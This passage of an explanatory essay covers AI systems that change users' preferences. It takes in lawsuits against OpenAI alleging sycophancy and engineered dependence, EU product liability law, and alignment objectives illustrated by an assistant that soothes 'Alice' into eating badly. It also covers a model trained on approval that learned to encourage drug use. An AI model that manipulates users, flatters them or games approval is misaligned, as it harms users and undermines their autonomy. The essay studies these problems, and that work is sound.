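On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. A state that sues over misleading claims doesn't necessarily have to prove why any one person became ill, which is the hardest question in the private cases.

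Private plaintiffs filed five more lawsuits against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October. Lawyers for three of the plaintiffs describe their cases in a press release (Tech Justice Law (2026)). One case concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, the lawyers say, had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other plaintiffs in the release, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. The lawyers trace this to Hill's existing wish to communicate with a loved one who had died and Works's existing wish for a reliable source of information.

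These allegations are one side's accounts, and no jury has heard them. If they are true, Habib's case involves origination, while in the other two ChatGPT exploited an existing desire and produced a new illness. The plaintiffs in all three cases can bring the same kinds of claim.

### Where the origin of a condition still matters

The origin of a condition affects how much a company owes. If an app gave a healthy girl an eating disorder, the company may owe compensation for all of it. If she was already ill, it owes only for the worsening. The New Jersey Courts' *Aggravation of the Preexisting Disability* (1997) bases the rule on whether the earlier condition was already causing harm or symptoms. If the condition was dormant and the defendant's conduct set it off, the plaintiff can recover for everything that followed.

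Dividing responsibility among several defendants is a separate step. Kaley's jury had to assign percentages that added up to 100, but the form listed only Meta and YouTube, not her parents, the children who bullied her or Kaley herself. Meta's 70% is therefore its share of the harm for which the jury compensated her. It doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her troubles.

Origin can also affect whether the company was negligent. The rule about vulnerable plaintiffs determines how much a negligent company owes, not whether it was negligent. If an app harms only people with a rare condition that nobody could have known about, its maker may not have been negligent. Negligence is more likely if the vulnerable group is large and the company has studied it, as Meta did when it surveyed teenagers who felt bad about their bodies.

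Chat logs complicate this because the same message can help both sides. If a boy told a chatbot that he had been suicidal for years, the company can use the message as evidence that his illness had another source. His parents can use it as evidence that the company's system had received a warning and that the later harm was foreseeable.

A plaintiff who sues over missing warnings also has to show that a warning would have helped. Kaley's mother learned of the risks from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps, and testified that she would never have given Kaley a phone if she had known. That is fairly strong evidence if her memory is reliable. An adult who already had a powerful craving would find this harder to prove, since many people smoke despite the warnings on cigarette packets. An existing desire therefore helps the company, but only against the claim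 about warnings, because the user could still argue that a safer design would have protected them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which can include diagnosed depression or an eating disorder but not ordinary unhappiness.

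An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court considers foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A recommender that learned to exploit vulnerable teenagers could therefore be defective even if no engineer had been careless, which would close part of the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described.

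The Directive also eases the burden of proof. A court must presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with evidence that the person would have become just as ill without the product.

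Earlier causes and other people's conduct are treated much as they are in California. A company remains fully liable even if someone else, such as a bully, contributed to the damage, but a court may reduce its liability if the injured person was at fault. The Directive doesn't define when a psychological illness is new rather than an old one made worse, and national courts will have to decide how to compensate each.

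The Directive's introductory text also says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A claim about a diet video would therefore probably fail, but a claim about the software that kept playing such videos might succeed. Chatbots are harder to classify because the software a company sells also produces the words that harm someone.

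## Choosing an alignment target that the system can itself change

Unlike courts, which deal with harm after it happens, developers have to decide in advance what a system should aim at. This decision is easy under the fourth premise of the amplification argument, which holds that desires are given, so AI should find out what people want and supply it. On this view, the *alignment target*, meaning whatever an AI system should serve, is the user's existing preferences.

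An instruction to follow the user's preferences is incomplete if the system can change them. It could refer to what the user wanted before using the system, what she wants while using it, or what she wants by the end.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

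### When no policy suits every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Let R_θ(t) be the score that someone in state of mind θ would give to what the system does at step t. The situation is ambiguous if there is no policy π that, for every reachable θ, maximizes

E[Σₜ R_θ(t)]

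We can make Alice's case precise with invented numbers. Suppose she can be either concerned or relaxed about her diet, and the assistant does one of three things each week for six weeks.

| | Encourage healthy eating | Do nothing | Soothe her and order fast food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned Alice | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Relaxed Alice | −10 | 0 | 10 |

She starts out concerned. If left alone, she would stay concerned for three weeks and then relax, as people often do with resolutions. A week of encouragement keeps her concerned for the next three weeks, while soothing relaxes her by the following week.

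Six weeks of encouragement is the best policy by concerned Alice's scores (24), while six weeks of soothing is the best by relaxed Alice's scores (60). No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the situation is ambiguous.

Changing a desire doesn't always create ambiguity. If the assistant only doubled concerned Alice's scores, to 8, 0 and −20, encouragement would still be best and there would be no ambiguity. Giving her a new love of jazz wouldn't create any about her diet either. Ambiguity depends on whether the change alters which policy is best by her own standards. Selective amplification can do that without adding a desire, so the definition doesn't depend on the distinction between amplifying and originating desires.

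### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. In the table, θₜ is Alice's state of mind in week t, θ₀ is her initial state, and θ_H is her final state. The recommendations follow from the invented scores above.

| Objective | What it maximizes, on average | What the assistant does for Alice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
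| Real-time reward | Σₜ R_θₜ(t): each week scored by Alice as she is that week | Soothes her from the first week | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σₜ R_θ_H(t): every week scored by Alice as she is at the end | Soothes her from the first week | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R_θ₀(t): every week scored by Alice as she was at the start | Encourages her throughout, whatever she says later | Locks in old preferences |
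| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ R_θ(t), with θ as it would have been that week without the assistant | Encourages her for three weeks, then switches to fast food | Gives up on improving on what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R_θₜ(t), using only policies that leave the path of her states of mind unchanged | Does nothing for three weeks, then orders fast food | Can rule out most help |
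| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t), one week at a time | Encourages her while she is concerned, and orders fast food if she relaxes | Ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R_θ*(t): every week scored by one state of mind, θ*, that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to decide which Alice is right |
| Unambiguously desirable reward | No single sum: every possible Alice must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Does nothing | Can permit too little |

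Real-time reward, which favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, also favours soothing, and so does final reward. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so if flattery, a confident tone or a missing fact won the rater over, the answer influenced the rater's state of mind before the rating was given.

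Final reward is more dangerous for Alice than real-time reward. Real-time reward favours soothing only if the assistant plans at least four weeks ahead. Over four weeks, soothing earns −10 + 30 = 20 and encouragement earns 16. Final reward favours soothing even over a single week, by 10 to 4, because it doesn't count concerned Alice's objection. Judging in hindsight has some merit, since a child who hates practising scales may be glad at age 20 to have done it, but it works well only if the system hasn't corrupted the person's later judgment.

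Privileged reward would avoid this if developers could identify the right judge. Carroll and colleagues place in this group Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Such people are hypothetical, so developers cannot ask them what they want. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth, who had a similar idea in 1952, thought the ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

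### Freezing preferences

Under initial reward, the assistant uses Alice's original scores, so it gains nothing from making her easier to please, but it also ignores changes of mind she has for good reasons. Suppose that in the third week a doctor tells her that the laboratory mixed up her test results and that she is healthy. She relaxes because she is better informed, yet the assistant keeps refusing her orders.

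The harm can be more serious in therapy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who approves of some of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, even though he would otherwise have come to question them later. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing his mind, they will be the same as before.

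A system may still interfere with people when the scores are frozen. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant pushes him into poetry to serve this ambition, and he finds that he hates being a poet. The assistant should still keep him writing poetry according to his original scores, however miserable he becomes.

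Natural-shift reward lets preferences develop, but only as far as they would have without the system. Thanks to three weeks of the assistant's encouragement, Alice still wants to eat healthily in the fourth week, but the assistant absurdly starts ordering her burgers because she would have given up by then without it. The objective is also a poor fit for a tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to help people get further than they would alone.

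### A veto for every possible self

The eighth objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, tries to allow good influence without having to define it. A policy π passes if

E[Σₜ R_θ(t)] under π ≥ E[Σₜ R_θ(t)] under inaction, for every reachable θ

The system may influence the person, so long as no version of the person ends up worse off, by that version's own standards, than if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the developer picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

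Suppose the assistant encourages Alice for *a* weeks and soothes her for *b* weeks. Concerned Alice accepts this if 4*a* − 10*b* ≥ 0, which requires at least 2.5 weeks of encouragement for every week of soothing. Relaxed Alice accepts it if −10*a* + 10*b* ≥ 0, which requires at least as many weeks of soothing as of encouragement. Both conditions hold only when *a* and *b* are zero, so the assistant is only permitted to do nothing.

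That result depends on how much the two Alices disagree. If the assistant could also find a restaurant with less salty burgers, and concerned Alice scored that option at 1 and relaxed Alice scored it at 3, the option would pass.

But disagreement among a person's possible selves tends to grow with the system's power, because the condition covers every state of mind the system could bring about, including those it could reach only by manipulation. An assistant able to persuade Alice that vegetables are poisonous would also have to satisfy the Alice who believes this. Any possible self can rule out an action, so a more persuasive system has more selves to satisfy and is allowed to do less for the actual person.

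Kanwal and Tran think the criterion would often recommend inaction in real cases. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is very cautious, but say that if no action meets it, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. This is sensible advice for a feed that nobody needs, but it fits Alice's case less well because she had asked for help.

A better formula may not exist. Bob has the same scores as Diana, the woman with the AI personal trainer, so any rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues still think developers can build acceptable assistants, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

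### Preferences about how preferences change

The scores leave out what Alice thinks about the change itself. When she told the assistant to refuse her later requests, she was expressing a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences she should have or how they should change. Carroll and colleagues say their model can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, because a person in it scores the system's actions, not the move from one state of mind to another. They suggest adding scores for such moves.

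An assistant could learn some of this by asking. On the first day, it might ask Alice what it should do if she later wants fast food. She might tell it to refuse, to wait an hour and then comply, or to comply only if her doctor has given her good news. The last answer would let the assistant comply if Alice relaxed because of new information, but not if she relaxed because the assistant had soothed her. Initial reward did not distinguish between these two cases.

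But relaxed Alice may have different meta-preferences. She may say that nobody should be bound by promises made in a panic, and then the developer has to choose between two sets of meta-preferences instead of two sets of scores. A system could also shape people's meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin warned about recommenders. Asking about meta-preferences early, before the system has had much influence, reduces this danger but brings back some of the problems of freezing.

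Still, meta-preferences may be easier to agree on than preferences. Both Alices might object to secret manipulation, even if they want different dinners.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, looks for a standard that doesn't depend on which version of the person we ask. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop talk, argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both kinds. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

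The legitimacy of a change in values depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new value is good. Ammann's provisional test is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Someone who suspects that jazz is worth the effort and spends months learning to enjoy it easily passes this test, but someone conditioned by a cult to love jazz fails it, even though both end up with the same taste.

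A recommendation feed falls between these cases. Someone with no opinion about jazz may become devoted to it after weeks of recommended videos. Nobody coerced them, but they did not set out to change, and the company may have recommended the videos more to raise revenue than to benefit them. Ammann regards such a case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

The result of this test does not depend on whether a desire was amplified or created. The person who learned to love jazz gained a new taste legitimately, while the cult leader who intensified a member's existing devotion probably changed her illegitimately.

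Alice's first request is an awkward case for the test because she deliberately gave up some of her ability to change course when she told the assistant to refuse her later. If legitimacy requires that ability at every moment, nobody could legitimately bind themselves to a diet, yet people often have good reasons to do so. A plausible fix is to let people give up control for a limited time if they understand what they are agreeing to.

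Applying the test also requires evidence about why someone changed, which choices alone rarely provide. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session.

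On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs, so the changes were not purely random. AI models trained on individual participants predicted choices with error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

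Many participants came to rely more heavily on the features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

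The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical cases over a few days, so the study doesn't show how much moral views change over years. But nobody tried to influence them between sessions. When an assistant sees Alice order a burger after three weeks of salads, the change is even harder to interpret, because the assistant's own earlier messages are another possible cause.

### Removing the reason to change people

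Engineers could try to avoid judging changes by making sure a system gains nothing from them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, *delicate* if developers find it hard to say what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their method trains a system to count only the rewards its actions earn by routes that don't pass through the delicate part.

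To do this for a user's preferences, the developer scores each action a as

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how the preferences would have developed if the system had taken a default action ā instead. If a clickbait video earns more clicks only because it makes the user more gullible, the extra clicks disappear from the score.

They illustrate this with a robot hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A shortcut earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary reward-maximizing robot pushes the person into a river. A robot trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the shortcut. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot uses the shortcut.

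An assistant built like this would encourage Alice while she was concerned, because it could not count the approval it would gain by soothing her until she relaxed. If a friend talked her out of her diet, it would order the burgers. It would also avoid natural-shift reward's absurd switch in the fourth week if it restarted the comparison each week from Alice's current state, but any influence it had in earlier weeks would then become part of the baseline.

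The method removes only the system's incentive to influence users' preferences. In a simulated news feed, it slowed the change in users' interests but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that a system not trying to influence them is unlikely to do harm. They think political views may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides. Preferences would be unstable if, for example, the content a user found most interesting also radicalized them.

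It is also hard to calculate what people's preferences would have been without the system's influence. Experiments alone can't identify the system's effects on preferences beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on a simulation or on assumptions about how people change.

The method treats strengthening a desire and creating one alike, because it blocks every route through the delicate part. Its protection therefore depends on what developers count as delicate. In the simulation, users' interests counted as delicate but their loyalty, which determined how often they came back, did not, on the grounds that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. A company could use the same reasoning to exempt the habit of opening its app, a habit many critics of feeds want to protect people from.

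### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will change people and tries to set limits on how. Its limits on the amount and speed of influence are two parts of one constraint. There are four others:

- *Inner coherence*: the system should not create too much conflict between someone's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
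- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran also call these constraints meta-preferences, but the meaning has changed, because designers impose these constraints, whereas Alice's meta-preferences are her own. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their list involves value judgments and is only one possibility.

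The inner coherence constraint comes closest to addressing selective amplification. A feed that strengthens a teenager's urge to watch diet videos until it overwhelms her wish to recover would create the kind of conflict this constraint limits, even if she already had both desires.

The constraint works less well for Alice, because soothing reduces her inner conflict. Once relaxed, she no longer worries about what she eats, and she has no regrets at the end, so soothing also passes reflective endorsement. Epistemic integrity rules out soothing her with falsehoods about salt and blood pressure, but it may not apply if the assistant says only true things and avoids the subject of her health.

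Bounded influence would then have to protect Alice, but with the invented numbers it can do the reverse. If the assistant did nothing, she would be concerned in weeks one to three and relaxed in weeks four to six. Soothing changes her state of mind for two weeks, the second and third, while encouragement changes it for three, the fourth to the sixth. A two-week limit would let the assistant soothe her but not give her the encouragement she had asked for.

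Kanwal and Tran can reply that inaction is the wrong baseline. If the baseline is a human dietitian who would have kept Alice concerned for all six weeks, encouragement changes nothing, while soothing her changes five of those weeks. That gives the right answer, but only because we have already decided that a good dietitian is the right standard.

### Replacing preferences with the norms of a role

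If a good dietitian is the standard, developers could align systems with that standard directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles instead of with anyone's preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected would negotiate what that ideal requires.

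Part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is a poor starting point when the reasons change or the values conflict. They also point out that people who rate chatbots' answers are usually judging how well an answer does a particular job, such as following instructions, rather than saying what they want overall. That is closer to applying a norm than to expressing a desire.

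They accept preferences as a target in some cases. When someone is buying groceries or planning a trip, it is often clear how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort, and a limited system can safely learn those weights. The difficulty comes with assistants that work with someone for a long time and across many parts of life.

A good dietitian would probably remember Alice's first request, ask what had changed, and tell her the truth about her health. They would not pretend her worries were groundless to get a better review, or try to control an adult's dinner for ever. This standard doesn't change just because Alice changes, which is its main advantage over all the objectives that use her scores.

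The norms of a role also permit creating some new desires and forbid strengthening some existing ones, so influence should be judged by whether it suits the role. A music teacher who gives a pupil a love of Bach is doing the job well, while a pharmacist who encourages a customer's existing craving for painkillers is doing the job badly.

But norms can change too, and AI systems may help change them. If hundreds of millions of people get used to assistants that always agree with them, many may come to think that a good assistant should always agree. The system could then alter its target after all, though it would usually have to change a great many people rather than one. A company that runs the negotiations might also write rules that suit its business. Some roles also have no settled human model. People broadly agree on what a dietitian should do, but not on what an AI companion should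 do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies have published rules for their chatbots that go beyond satisfying the user. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

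The constitution permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone may ask for code without wanting to learn to write it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping them find other support. The constitution rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning, and it treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

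OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025) puts more weight on whose purposes the model serves. It forbids the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda, whether by manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis, and from adopting OpenAI's revenue as a goal. It also discourages sycophancy and tells the assistant to avoid relationships that weaken a user's capacity for human connection or interest in having it.

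Anthropic mainly uses a form of the endorsement test, backed by a test of openness. OpenAI judges manipulation by its purpose and dependence by its outcome. None of these tests requires knowing whether a desire is new. A chatbot would break both companies' rules if it persuaded an undecided transplant patient to skip a dose by leaving out the risk, whether or not the patient had already wanted to skip it.

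The objection about hindsight applies to reflective endorsement. The constitution doesn't specify whether the person should reflect before or after being influenced, and Alice might sincerely endorse her reliance on an assistant after it has soothed her. The test of openness helps because an assistant that was soothing Alice to keep her satisfied would probably be unwilling to tell her so.

OpenAI's rule on dependence avoids this problem by naming a change that counts as bad even if the user is later happy with it. That makes the rule easier to check but also more paternalistic, since an adult might reasonably decide to spend less time with other people. In the 28-day trial with ChatGPT, people assigned to personal conversations became less likely to choose a human to discuss personal issues with. Taken literally, this is a loss of interest in human connection. To apply Anthropic's test to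 the same people, researchers would have to ask them whether they welcomed the change, preferably before and after it.

Written rules are also only one influence on what a model learns. When researchers further trained a safety-trained model on simulated users' approval, it learned to encourage drug use. A company that publishes good rules therefore still has to check that its training doesn't reward breaking them.
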